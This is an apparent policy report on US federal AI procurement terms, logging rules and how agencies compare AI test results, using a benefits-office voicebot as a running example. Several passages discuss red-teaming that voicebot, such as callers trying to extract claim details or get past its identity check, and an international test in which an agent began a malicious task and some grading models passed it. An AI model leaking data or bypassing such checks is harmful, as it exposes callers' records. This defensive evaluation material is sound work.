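In M-25-22, its purchasing memorandum issued the same day as M-25-21, OMB tells agencies to seek contract terms that let them test and monitor an AI system throughout the contract and, for high-impact uses, carry out the seven practices. Suppliers should tell the agency before they add new AI features, and may not train commercial models on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. OMB left the wording of these terms to each agency and did not carry over the 72-hour notice of serious AI malfunctions that it had sought in M-24-18.

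M-26-04, from December 2025, covers only language models. It implements an executive order under which agencies may buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", which roughly require a model to be truthful and ideologically neutral. At a minimum, agencies must obtain the supplier's acceptable-use policy, guidance for users, a way to send feedback, and a model or system card, which describes how the developer built and tested the model.

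This minimum does not include red-team results. An agency can request them in a second tier of information, on matters such as training and evaluation, when its planned use requires more detail. Large developers' system cards often summarise red teaming anyway, but only of the model, not the assembled voicebot.

### How GSA's clause took shape

GSA released its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. Industry objected, and on 17 June GSA published a heavily revised draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The comment period closed on 3 August.

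GSA has since adopted the clause, numbered GSAR 552.239-7001, as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contracting officers, who sign and manage contracts, could use the clause immediately and may add it to existing contracts. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a regulation. Making it a regulation would involve another round of public comment.

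| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | All AI | Language models that process government data, except in common products such as word processors | Language models that handle government data and are a material feature of the product, including document and productivity tools |
| Companies covered besides the main contractor | Any "service provider" | Firms in four supply-chain roles | Subcontractors that handle government data |
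| Foreign AI | Banned | Preference for US firms; ban on components under adversary governments' control | Main contractors need not pass foreign-control terms down for fully open models and open-source components |
| When the government can suspend use | Until the contractor deals with performance problems | Until the contractor deals with performance problems | At any time |
| Contractor's share of the cost of removing the system, if the government terminates for cause | Reasonable costs | Up to a percentage set in the contract | Up to 25% of the affected order |

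The change from all AI to language models leaves a large gap. A fraud detector that scores claims with ordinary statistics, or a camera system that matches faces, can be high-impact under OMB's rules and still fall outside GSA's clause. The clause is meant for GSA's own government-wide contracts, as the law firm Alston & Bird explains. An agency that buys a face-matching system under its own contract has to negotiate testing and logging terms itself, using M-25-22 as a guide.

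### Which companies have to comply

In March, GSA proposed making the main contractor responsible for every company whose AI it used. The June draft split the supply chain into four roles: developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider. Each role had its own version of the clause, which the main contractor had to pass down, and a firm with two roles would receive two versions. For the voicebot, the small company would probably be the integrator and the model's maker the developer.

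The June design would have given the benefits office a much better chance of getting records from the developer. But Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, pointed out that the design applied to firms that might have no part in the main contract. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, wrote that some firms might not know they were supporting one. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, is in this position. Anyone can download the model, so the developer has no customer to sign terms with. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called these obligations unworkable for such developers.

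Companies disagreed about who should carry the duties instead. BSA, a software trade association, asked GSA to limit the clause to developers of language models and to exempt service providers unless they build custom systems for the government. Nvidia, which publishes its own models, argued that obligations should follow the data rather than depend on who developed the model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) that the terms assumed the contractor ran the model, which many integrators do not. Each proposal would have moved the work to somebody else, but the practical point behind them is sound, because a company cannot hand over a log it has no power to obtain.

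GSA largely accepted Nvidia's position. It dropped the four roles, and a main contractor now has to pass the clause down only to subcontractors that handle government data. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that the contractor must use best efforts to vet these subcontractors and show compliance through the passed-down terms, the subcontractors' attestations and records of its own checks.

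For the benefits office, whether the clause reaches the model's developer depends on how the voicebot is built. If callers' words go to the developer's servers, the developer handles government data and the clause should apply to it. If the small company downloads the model and runs it itself, the clause doesn't reach the developer. That matters less than it seems, because the small company then controls the version, can keep an old one for investigators, and has no excuse for missing logs. The attestations are weaker, because a subcontractor can sign one without having tested anything.

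### The right to test

In the March draft, GSA reserved the right to run automated assessments at any time, using the government's own benchmarks, on the system "as deployed and configured for government users". Testing the deployed system is valuable because a supplier's demonstration version may have different filters and no link to the claims database. The contractor had to provide the tools for the tests, but the government did not have to reveal its questions.

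Secret benchmarks came up at GSA's listening session in July, according to Alston & Bird. Suppliers cannot dispute a bad result or easily find its cause without seeing the test questions. But if they see the questions beforehand, they can tune the product to pass, which is why OMB tried in 2024 to keep evaluation data away from them. An agency can deal with both problems by keeping the questions secret until the test is over, then giving the supplier the ones its product failed and writing replacements.

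The final clause keeps the right to run automated assessments, including for bias, truthfulness and safety. However, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) notes that the contractor now owes only "best efforts" to provide the testing tools. Zava, who writes about running AI systems in organisations, would try the testing route during the pilot. This seems wise, because an agency that first asks for it after a failure may find that nobody has built it.

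Many suppliers' standard terms forbid customers to bypass safeguards or send large numbers of automated queries, and a red team may need to do both. GSA gives its clause priority over any conflicting terms of service, including those that users accept with a click. This protects an agency that runs an automated attack tool against the voicebot, but it may not protect a claims officer who tries by hand to make the voicebot reveal an address, because the testing right covers automated assessments. Agencies should therefore write human red teaming into each order, along with permission to attack the parts that other companies run.

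The most heated objection to the testing right concerned politics. The final clause lets the government assess models for "unsolicited ideological content" but does not define the phrase. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. Since the government can suspend a model at any time, an official could use a vague test to pressure a supplier. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thinks the final wording leaves less room for such pressure than the drafts did. Publishing the scoring rules after each test would reduce that room further.

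### Getting the logs

The March draft required AI systems to summarise the steps they took between input and output. The summary had to cover decision points, which model handled the request and why, and what the system had looked up, with links and relevant excerpts. In the case of the wrong deadline, the excerpt would show whether the voicebot had found the right passage in the appeals guide.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replied that integrators cannot compel a developer to disclose such steps. GSA's final wording partly addresses this objection. According to Zava, the contractor must supply a summary of recorded actions, model routing, retrieval sources and access by human reviewers, but only to the extent that the system performs and records those functions. If a required capability does not exist when the government awards the contract, the contractor may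 develop it on a best-effort basis and offer an interim solution. The summary must be available through a documented software interface, with an audit trail for administrators.

GSA also states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", which is consistent with the research on models' stated reasoning.

The words "so far as the system records" give the supplier wide discretion over what to log, so a supplier whose voicebot logs little can comply by handing over little information. An agency that wants a full audit trail should specify the required fields in its order and check one real record before signing.

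When the contract ends, GSA's terms require the contractor to permanently delete all government data, including copies and backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. In the March draft, government data expressly included logs. Deleting them protects callers' privacy but could destroy the record that a veteran needs for an appeal a year later. The benefits office should copy its logs to its own storage throughout the contract, since text logs cost little to store, and check that the copies are complete before the supplier deletes anything.

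GSA's "eyes off" rule has a similar drawback. The March draft barred a supplier's staff from reading government data except where strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. A supplier under this rule is less likely to notice that the voicebot has been misquoting deadlines, so the agency has to sample the calls itself.

### When the supplier must report a failure

Both drafts required contractors to report an incident to the contracting officer within 72 hours, complete CISA's incident form, send daily updates until they had resolved the incident, and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days. PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026) summarises the June version of these terms. In the March draft, the 72 hours began when the contractor discovered a suspected or confirmed incident, so it could not wait for its investigation to finish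 before reporting. The final clause sets a 72-hour limit for reporting a material violation of the clause itself to the contracting officer.

The March draft took its definition of an incident from federal cybersecurity law, which does not normally cover wrong answers. For such faults, GSA proposed only a channel for the government to raise "operational concerns" with the contractor. Information would flow from the agency to the contractor, even though the contractor may be the one that knows other customers have the same fault.

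The 90 days also ran from the incident, while the 72 hours ran from its discovery. If somebody broke into the voicebot on 1 March and the supplier found out on 10 June, the minimum period would already have ended on 30 May. It would be safer to start the 90 days at discovery and forbid routine deletion of recent logs.

### Notice of model changes

GSA has separate rules for replacing a model and for changes that make the service worse. Before a contractor replaces or withdraws a model, it must use reasonable efforts to give the government access to both the old model and its successor for at least 30 days for a major version, or 15 days for a minor one. During that time, the benefits office could test both models on its questions with known answers and replay its recorded attacks on the new one.

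Contractors do not always control when a model is withdrawn. If another company withdraws it, the final clause requires the contractor only to notify the agency within five business days and to make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. In a current example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude on 30 November. A contractor that used all five business days would have told the agency on 7 October, leaving 54 days, enough for a 30-day trial if the contractor arranges access promptly.

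Under the other duty, the contractor must notify the government within seven days of finding that a change has materially worsened bias, performance or truthfulness, or weakened the system's safeguards. The March draft also required the notice to explain the change, its purpose and how the contractor had evaluated it.

A seven-day notification period can be long for a busy service. If an update on 1 March makes the voicebot less accurate about deadlines and the supplier notices on 15 March, the supplier has until 22 March to tell the agency. At 50,000 calls a day, the voicebot will have taken about a million calls by then. The supplier also judges whether a change has made the system worse, so an agency may hear nothing about an update that the supplier considers an improvement. A benefits office could ask the voicebot the same 100 questions every night and investigate when the answers change.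 It could not realistically insist on approving each material change to a commercial model, as national security bodies must.

### Cost and trade secrets

PSC wanted GSA to phase the clause in and reduce compliance burdens it considered disproportionate. GSA's spokesperson told Will that the revisions were meant to reduce duplicated compliance work and make the clause more commercially workable. PSC's objection is strongest for small firms. A company with one federal customer has to vet its suppliers, build an interface for logs and prepare for 72-hour notices, while a large competitor can spread the same work over hundreds of contracts. If small firms stop bidding, agencies will depend even more on a few large suppliers. Shared testing tools and a standard log interface would help small firms more than weaker duties, and the agency would still get its evidence.

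Palantir called on GSA to withdraw the rule altogether. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, lists Microsoft and Nvidia among the other critics of the June draft and reports that a main concern was the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

Trade secrets are a reasonable concern when the government requests documents. The March draft let it request material on an AI system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters", partly so that agencies could complete the impact assessments that OMB requires. The June draft includes an exception for trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Secrecy is a much weaker argument against testing, because a tester can call the voicebot 300 times without seeing any of the supplier's code. An agency that accepts less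 documentation should therefore insist on more access for testing.

### What a cloud security authorisation covers

Many suppliers already have an authorisation from FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses the security of cloud services so that each agency does not have to start from scratch. Assessors check, for example, who can log in, how the provider encrypts data, whether it fixes known flaws and how it responds to intrusions. GSA relies on this work, and its March draft gave FedRAMP's procedures for communicating and responding to incidents precedence over the contract wherever the two conflicted. Those procedures have traditionally required reports within one hour, so an authorised supplier could face a much shorter deadline than GSA's 72 hours.

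Little of a FedRAMP assessment concerns how the AI behaves. An authorisation is good evidence that a stranger cannot easily break into the server that holds the claims. It is much weaker evidence that a caller cannot persuade the voicebot, which has permission to open the files, to read a claim aloud, and it is no evidence that the voicebot quotes the right deadline. The assessment also leaves out the instructions, documents and database permissions that the benefits office adds to the provider's service. An agency can reuse FedRAMP evidence for access controls and encryption, and spend the time it saves on testing the assembled voicebot.

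### Europe's model clauses

European public bodies can use model contract clauses for buying AI, which a network of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The clauses have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. In the full version, the supplier promises the buyer that it will meet the AI Act's main requirements on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy and security. The buyer can audit the supplier's compliance, and the supplier must help the buyer explain individual decisions to the people affected.

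These clauses suit the fraud detector better than GSA's do because they cover every kind of AI. They also let a public body impose the requirements by contract before the Act's own duties for high-risk systems start. They leave payment, liability and intellectual property to the rest of the contract. Their weakness is that nobody has to use them, and a supplier can refuse them or charge more. A town council that wants one voicebot has little power to insist, whereas a company that refuses GSA's clause risks losing access to contracts used across the US government.

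## What should be fixed centrally and what left to each agency?

A central body should specify the evidence every agency must produce and a few results that the central body can check, and let agencies choose their own tools and most of their procedures. The best test of the opposite approach is a 2021 US logging rule that named products, formats and even file locations. Two years later, 20 of the 23 large civilian agencies that auditors checked had not reached the required logging level.

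### Four kinds of rule

Suppose that a central body wants every benefits office to attack its voicebot before launch. It could write the rule in four ways:

- Name the tool: "Test the voicebot with this scanner."
- Name the procedure: "Make 300 calls from this script and have two people score each one."
- Name the result: "The voicebot must not give claim details to a caller who has not passed the identity check."
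- Name the evidence: "Send us the recordings, the number of attempts of each kind, the scoring rule and the results."

| The rule names | Cost | Comparability | Ease of evasion | How fast it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | Low for agencies that own it, high for those that must replace something that works | High where the tool fits the system | Easy: run it and ignore the output | Fast, because products change |
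| A procedure | Predictable | High if the steps are precise | Fairly easy: follow the steps without trying hard | Fairly fast, because attacks change |
| A result | Varies, since agencies can choose the cheapest route | High only if everyone measures it the same way | Hard if outsiders can measure it, easy if only the agency can | Slowly |
| The evidence | Moderate, since agencies must keep and send records | High if the definitions are common | Harder, because a reviewer can check the records again | Slowly |

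A red-teaming rule that names one tool also causes every agency to miss the same flaws. In the GreyZone experiment, each automated tool missed weaknesses that another found. A fixed list of attacks has a similar problem, and NIST advises organisations to keep monitoring and updating their AI security instead.

Procedures need precise wording. CISA's playbook for responding to cyberattacks tells agencies to hold "regular" recovery exercises but doesn't define "regular". GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023), an audit of 23 agencies, found that officials at eight of them cited an exercise led by the Department of Homeland Security. Others said they didn't have to test full recovery or held no such exercises. All 23 had substantially completed the playbook's preparation steps, but none had fully completed them, partly because the instructions lacked detail.

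Rules that specify results leave agencies the most freedom, but can be too loose to allow comparison between agencies. For example, the Government of Canada's *Event Logging Guidance* has departments keep logs that enable monitoring, reporting and analysis, and two departments could satisfy that with very different logs. Some results are also impossible to certify. An agency can't prove that a voicebot will never leak a claim, so the central body has to ask for evidence of how hard the agency tried.

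Complete records can still be poor evidence. An office could send full records of 300 weak test calls. If the central body checks only that every field is filled in, it will not find out that the tests were weak, so someone also has to listen to a sample of the calls.

### The rule that named almost everything

In December 2020, the US government learned that foreign attackers had entered federal networks through SolarWinds network management software, which many agencies used. Agencies needed logs to work out what the attackers had done. The following August, OMB's acting director, Shalanda Young, issued memorandum M-21-31.

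*Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021) specified which logs agencies had to keep, in what format and for how long. The technical appendix listed individual Amazon, Microsoft and Google services, and the folders where Apple and Linux computers store logs. Agencies had to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage. For Google's cloud, the active period was only six months. Microsoft had renamed one of the listed products, Azure Active Directory, by the end of 2023.

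Young ranked the logs from 0 (most useful for detecting threats) to 3 (least useful). The ranking did little to help agencies decide where to start, because the list of logs ranked 0 alone filled about 15 pages, and agencies had to collect all of those logs to leave the bottom level.

GAO counted how many of the 23 agencies had reached each level by August 2023:

| Level | Logs required | Deadline | Agencies |
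|---|---|---|---|
| 0, not effective | Some or all of the most important logs missing | None | 17 |
| 1, basic | All of the most important logs | 27 August 2022 | 3 |
| 2, intermediate | The most important and intermediate logs | 27 February 2023 | 0 |
| 3, advanced | All logs on the list | 27 August 2023 | 3 |

These figures exaggerate how unprepared the agencies were. An agency stayed at level 0 until all its systems had reached level 1. One official said his agency had completed 98% of the level 1 requirements, yet it got the same score as an agency that had barely started. OMB could not tell from the levels whether an agency needed a month or years.

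Still, many agencies lacked the storage and money to comply. One agency collected 7 terabytes of logs a day and estimated it would have to collect 70 to comply. Keeping all of that in active storage for a year would take about 25,600 terabytes. Officials at 17 agencies cited a shortage of money or other resources, and 17 agencies needed more storage. One agency estimated that compliance would take more than nine years unless it got enough extra money for contractors.

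The three agencies that reached level 3 had help from earlier work or from a supplier. The Department of Agriculture and the Small Business Administration had begun consolidating their security services before the memorandum came out. The National Science Foundation worked closely with its log analysis supplier and bought better licences.

Naming products and formats contributed to the failure, but so did the scoring, the volume of data and the two-year timetable, within which agencies struggled to get funding. A different design worked better for another requirement that arose from the same executive order. Agencies had to install software that monitors laptops and servers for signs of attack. OMB set a target of 80% of devices by the end of September 2023 and let agencies pick their own products. By August, 16 of the 23 agencies had reached the target.

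That comparison favours setting a measurable target and letting agencies choose the product, but it doesn't isolate the effect of doing so. Installing one kind of software is easier than collecting dozens of kinds of logs. CISA also had $257 million to help agencies with this software and a related monitoring programme.

GAO recommended that agencies meet the logging requirements in full. Federal News Network reports that CISA and Microsoft began offering advanced logging free to a handful of agencies in 2024, and later to all agencies. But OMB dropped the old logging rule in May 2026.

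### What replaced it

The Office of Management and Budget said in M-26-14 that some of the old requirements, such as keeping vast quantities of data without a clear use, "proved neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies". The memo replaced the list of log types with 11 activities that logs must support, such as tracing which data an intruder changed. Agencies now decide which logs they need to support these activities.

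OMB also changed progress reporting so that agencies give the percentage of their systems at each level. An agency with 98 compliant systems out of 100 can report 98% instead of zero.

Logs can be stored locally. M-21-31 required agencies to forward their logs to central systems in nearly real time, but M-26-14 lets them leave logs where they are if the agency's top security operations centre, which monitors all its networks, can readily reach them. An agency may forward logs to one place, give the centre access to several separate stores, or combine the two. The benefits office's voicebot logs could therefore remain on its supplier's cloud.

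Permission to see a log is of little use if finding the right file takes three days, so the security centre could test access each month by picking a voicebot call at random and timing how long it takes to retrieve the record.

CISA published the technical guidance for the new rule, its Logging Reference Architecture, on 20 August 2026. Help Net Security quotes CISA as saying that a central store is worse than separate stores under strong common rules if it strips out context, causes long delays or becomes a "fragile chokepoint". CISA also warns agencies against keeping the only lasting copy of an event in their security analysis software. According to Barmettler, CISA doesn't prescribe products and judges a log by whether investigators can use it. A connected log source can still fail if events arrive late or fields are missing.

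Letting each agency write its own logging plan makes agencies harder to compare. OMB measures coverage against the logs that each agency's plan requires, so two agencies can both report 90% while recording different things, and a plan that requires less is easier to fulfil. The 11 activities set a minimum, and OMB and CISA receive the plans, but OMB set out no procedure for rejecting a weak one.

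The changeover was also clumsy. OMB cancelled the old rule on 22 May, three months before the new guidance existed. *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026) gives 18 November as the deadline for agencies' plans, and agencies have until 18 December to reach the new Level 1. That left them with no level to meet for almost seven months. Nick Leiserson, a former Biden administration official, told CyberScoop in *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* that the gap gave agencies a reason not to budget for logging. OMB could have avoided this by keeping the old Level 1 in force until the new one took effect.

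### What CISA's architecture asks of AI systems

In M-26-14, OMB told CISA only to discuss how AI could improve monitoring and investigations, but CISA went further. Barmettler, whose company sells logging services to agencies, writes that agencies should log users' prompts, the system's standing instructions, model outputs, agents' decisions and actions, and the model's origin and versions. The logs need enough context to show whether somebody manipulated a prompt or got past a guardrail.

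This closes much of the gap in the memorandum, because the log would contain the voicebot's answer. Barmettler's list omits what the clerk did next, so an agency would still have to add the human action and the final decision to get a full audit trail.

The division between the two documents is worth copying. The aims are in a memorandum from the budget office, and the technical detail is in guidance that CISA must review at least once a year. CISA could therefore add AI agents without waiting for a new memorandum. But every update starts a new set of deadlines. Agencies have 30 days to revise their plans, 60 to reach Level 2 and 120 to reach Level 3, so if CISA made major changes every year, an agency could spend a third of each year catching up. Small corrections should not start new deadlines.

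### Allowing for differences

Even a well-designed minimum will fit some systems badly, so one option is to vary the duties by risk. Edwards reports that CISA already does this for security flaws, setting agencies' repair deadlines by how exposed a flaw is and how likely attackers are to use it. For AI, it is most useful to divide systems by what they can do. A voicebot that gives out opening hours needs little testing. For one that reads claims, testers should try to get past its identity check, and one that changes bank details needs testers from outside the agency.

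Agencies have a reason to choose a low tier, so the central body should publish worked examples and check a sample of agencies' choices. A tier based on permissions is easier to check than one based on whether AI is the "principal basis" for a decision, because a reviewer can look up whether the voicebot's account can change a claim.

Another option is to tailor security measures to each kind of system. NIST keeps a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay adapts it to one kind of system by specifying which controls apply and adding guidance. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* proposes overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The voicebot would use the generative AI overlay, and also the single-agent overlay once it could act on claims.

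The overlays are still in development. NIST (2026) planned to release drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026 and final versions of all five in 2027. Because the overlays deal with cybersecurity, even the finished set is unlikely to cover how a benefits office should test whether its voicebot gives the right deadline, so claims officers will still have to write those tests.

An agency can sometimes achieve the aim of a rule by another method. If the voicebot's supplier refuses to release its logs of tool calls, for example, the benefits office might propose using the log from its claims database, which shows every record the voicebot opened. A central body could accept this as equivalent for a voicebot that can only read claims, but not for one that also sends emails, because the database log would not record them.

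An equivalence decision should state the aim of the original rule, the evidence for the alternative and the systems it covers. The central body should publish it, so that the next office with the same supplier doesn't have to argue the case again. The *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* from OWASP, a non-profit software security group, could save some work because it links 51 weaknesses in generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and ISO. But a link between two controls means only that they address the same weakness, and one may be much stronger than the other.

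An agency with no equivalent method may need a temporary exception. GAO's findings suggest that without a formal system for exceptions, delays can be long or open-ended. Seven agencies expected to reach the top logging level one to three years late, and ten gave no updated date. An exception should name the missing requirement, the official responsible, the interim protection and the end date. For example, an office without a full audit trail could have 90 days to build one, during which the voicebot may answer general questions but not open claims. Limiting what the system may do gives the office a reason to finish, while renewing a waiver each year under M-25-21 may not.

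### Shared services

A central body can also do some of the work itself, for example by running a model gateway or a shared testing service. Agencies send all their requests to AI models through the gateway, which can log every prompt and answer in the same way, apply the same filters, and block a faulty model version for everyone at once. In August 2025, the US General Services Administration launched USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to models from several companies. Singapore's Government Technology Agency has built a testing service, Litmus, and a filtering service, Sentinel, for public bodies.

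Small agencies gain the most from a gateway, since they can't justify a red team or logging software of their own. But a gateway can log only what passes through it. It would record the voicebot's answer about the deadline but not whether the clerk corrected it, and it might miss a payment the voicebot made through a direct link to the claims database. Agencies that use a gateway would still need their own logs.

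Central teams also have limited capacity. According to GAO, CISA's incident response team helped 14 agencies in the 2021 financial year and 11 in 2022. Testing is different work, but a team testing 14 systems a year would need about 32 years to cover the 445 high-impact uses that agencies reported for 2025. A shared testing service would have to start with products that many agencies use and with agencies that have no testers.

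The more agencies rely on one service, the more harm its failures do. An outage at a shared gateway could silence every voicebot that connects through it, and a faulty filter could block the same legitimate question at 30 agencies. The service's store of prompts would also be an especially valuable target for spies. When each agency has its own arrangement, most faults affect only that agency, though agencies that buy the same product already share some of this risk.

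Dependence on central services is a slower problem. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*, reports that CISA plans a yearlong review of its services while it rebuilds after staffing cuts. An agency that had dismissed its own testers because CISA's were free could be left with none if CISA ended that service. Central funding therefore needs to last as long as the duty it supports. Agencies should also be able to export their logs from a shared service and keep a simple fallback, such as sending calls to clerks.

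The body that sets the standard would also have a conflict of interest if it ran the gateway, because it would have to judge its own product. A separate body should test the gateway to the same standard as any commercial alternative.

### A division of duties

| Duty | Who should have it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Define terms and the evidence every agency must produce | Central standard-setter | Agencies' results mean little side by side if each defines a successful attack differently |
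| Forbid a few checkable failures, such as launching with a known, repeatable leak | Central standard-setter | A caller's basic protection should not depend on which office answers |
| Estimate the cost before setting deadlines | Budget office | Agencies could not fund M-21-31 within its two-year timetable |
| Maintain shared attacks and technical guidance | Central technical agency | Attacks change faster than a budget office can rewrite its rules |
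| Set risk tiers and check a sample of agencies' choices | Central standard-setter | Agencies have a reason to rate their own systems too low |
| Choose tools, suppliers and places to store logs | Agency | It knows which of its existing systems work and what replacing them would cost |
| Write tests for the service itself | Agency | Claims officers know the right deadlines, and a central tester probably doesn't |
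| Rule on equivalent methods and publish the decisions | Central technical agency | An agency should not approve its own substitute, and one decision can serve many offices |
| Grant a first, short exception | Senior agency official, who notifies the standard-setter | Some problems cannot wait for a central decision |
| Extend an exception | Central standard-setter | Otherwise agencies can keep renewing temporary exceptions |
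| Run optional gateways and testing teams | A central service separate from the standard-setter | Small agencies need the help, and nobody should grade their own product |
| Decide whether to launch, restrict or switch off a system | Named agency official | That official answers for the service and can act at once |

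## How can results and logs from different tools be compared?

Agencies can compare logs and test results from different tools if they agree on what each field means and how to score each test, and then check that each tool follows the agreement. A shared file format alone is not enough, because two tools can record different things in the same field.

Suppose two agencies give their AI assistants the same guide to tribunal appeals. Agency A, a benefits office, buys a hosted chat assistant and can only send it questions and read the replies. Agency B, a housing office, runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own servers. Both log a "status" for every reply, but Agency A records "success" when the supplier's service returns an answer, while Agency B records it when a checking program finds a source cited in the answer. A central body could not combine these results into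 a meaningful success rate.

Published formats have the same problem. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common names for the data that software records about its own operation. One of its fields names the AI provider, but *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* warns that the company listed may not be the one that provides the model, since one company's service can host another's model. Anyone who counts faults by provider could therefore blame the wrong company.

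### How the test harness changes the score

Test results vary with the harness, the software that runs and scores the tests. The best evidence comes from an international network of government AI testing institutes, which has run the same tests in several countries.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot in autumn 2024 in which the US, UK and Singapore institutes gave one open model, Llama 3.1 405B, the same school mathematics questions. Singapore first measured a score of 89.9%, while the US measured 96.4%. The teams compared code and transcripts and traced the differences to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much the model was allowed to write. After they aligned these details, Singapore's score for the same model rose to 96.2%.

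Prompts also affected scores. On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the same model scored 73.3 out of 100 in the UK, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the US. The US team had spent longer refining its prompt and had asked the model to reason in writing before answering. Someone who saw only the US score could not tell how much of it was due to the prompt.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a later exercise that varied the settings one at a time. Two AI agents attempted 119 security puzzles ten times each. The choice of puzzle set affected the results most. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on the easier puzzles by about 39%. It barely affected the other model, probably because that model's other settings limited the randomness. Rewording the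 prompt had no statistically significant effect, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process barely helped.

Errors in the test caused some of the failures. In one puzzle, the instructions were to open a file called encrypt.txt, but the file was named encrypt.py, and four of ten attempts failed as a result.

Graders are another source of disagreement. Many harnesses use a second language model to score the one being tested. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an earlier exercise on safety rules in different languages. That exercise used one grading model, so the network tried two this time. Depending on the language, one model's grades differed from those of human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other's on 23% to 41%. The grading models were usually more lenient. For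 example, people failed an agent that started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, while some grading models passed it because it had not finished the task.

More precise questions help graders agree. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by Singapore and South Korea in which each task had 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an email contained a software password. Human reviewers agreed with the grading model on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. Agreement looks better when counted by single criterion than by whole run, and Singapore's figure for whole runs was 91.7%.

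The two institutes' results did not match even when they used the same grading model. Each institute built its own harness and used it to run three unnamed models, labelled X, Y and Z here, ten times on each of 12 office tasks. The table shows the share of correctness criteria each model met on the six tasks Korea designed.

| Model | Singapore's harness | Korea's harness |
|---|---|---|
| X | 86.4% | 90.2% |
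| Y | 93.5% | 84.5% |
| Z | 89.7% | 74.2% |

An agency would have chosen Y based on Singapore's results but X based on Korea's. Part of the gap comes from which runs each harness counted. Singapore excluded 17 of its 180 runs because they hit a limit, while Korea had no such runs. If those 17 count as complete failures, Singapore's figures drop to 81.3%, 86.5% and 79.0%, but Y still comes first.

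Singapore also stopped an agent after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages, and one step can contain several messages. Korea's agents had to use a tool to question the simulated user, while Singapore's harness alternated turns. Baek and colleagues kept such differences on purpose, and as a result nobody can tell which mattered most. Some findings were the same under both harnesses. For example, both institutes found Y the safest model overall.

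The exercise also shows why a safety score should be reported with a count of the criteria that went untested. An agent that gives up before it opens a confidential file can't leak the file. Baek and colleagues marked untested criteria "not applicable" and left them out of the safety score. For model Z on Korea's tasks, this removed 2.5% of safety criteria in Singapore's harness and 19.1% in Korea's. In one case, an agent read the titles of some reports but never opened the sensitive text. The grading model labelled this safe, but the human reviewer said the test had not happened.

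The network has since written guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers the model settings and scoring criteria that evaluators need to align before comparing results, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### What agencies can build on

OpenTelemetry's conventions are the closest match for logs of AI activity. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) lists names for model calls, the amount of text processed, agents' steps, tool use and test scores. The conventions moved to their own repository in June 2026 and, as of 21 August, were still in development with no official release. Recording prompts and replies is optional and off by default, so Agency A could follow the conventions and still have no copy of what its assistant told a caller. The operations that Wang lists also don't include what a clerk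 did with the answer.

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common format for security events. VentureBeat gives the example of an employee who logs in from San Francisco and, two minutes later, opens a file from New York. To notice this, a security team has to match records from tools that describe logins differently. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports that version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added details of AI models and messages. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN body, planned to ratify the framework as an international standard by June. lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, a republished copy of the schema, shows that version 1.9.0 was already in development and that the AI details are optional, so a valid record can omit the model altogether. The format is therefore better suited to recording a break-in than an AI system's mistake,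 such as giving someone the wrong deadline.

OSCAL, a language developed by NIST, puts security plans and assessments into a form that software can read, but it isn't designed to record individual calls or judge an AI's answers. Adoption has been slow. FedRAMP processed more than 100 authorisations through its traditional route in 2025, and suppliers submitted none of them in OSCAL, so agencies had no OSCAL files to read. MeriTalk reports that Veterans Affairs was the first agency to submit its own security plan in OSCAL, ahead of a July 2026 deadline for agencies' tools to handle the format.

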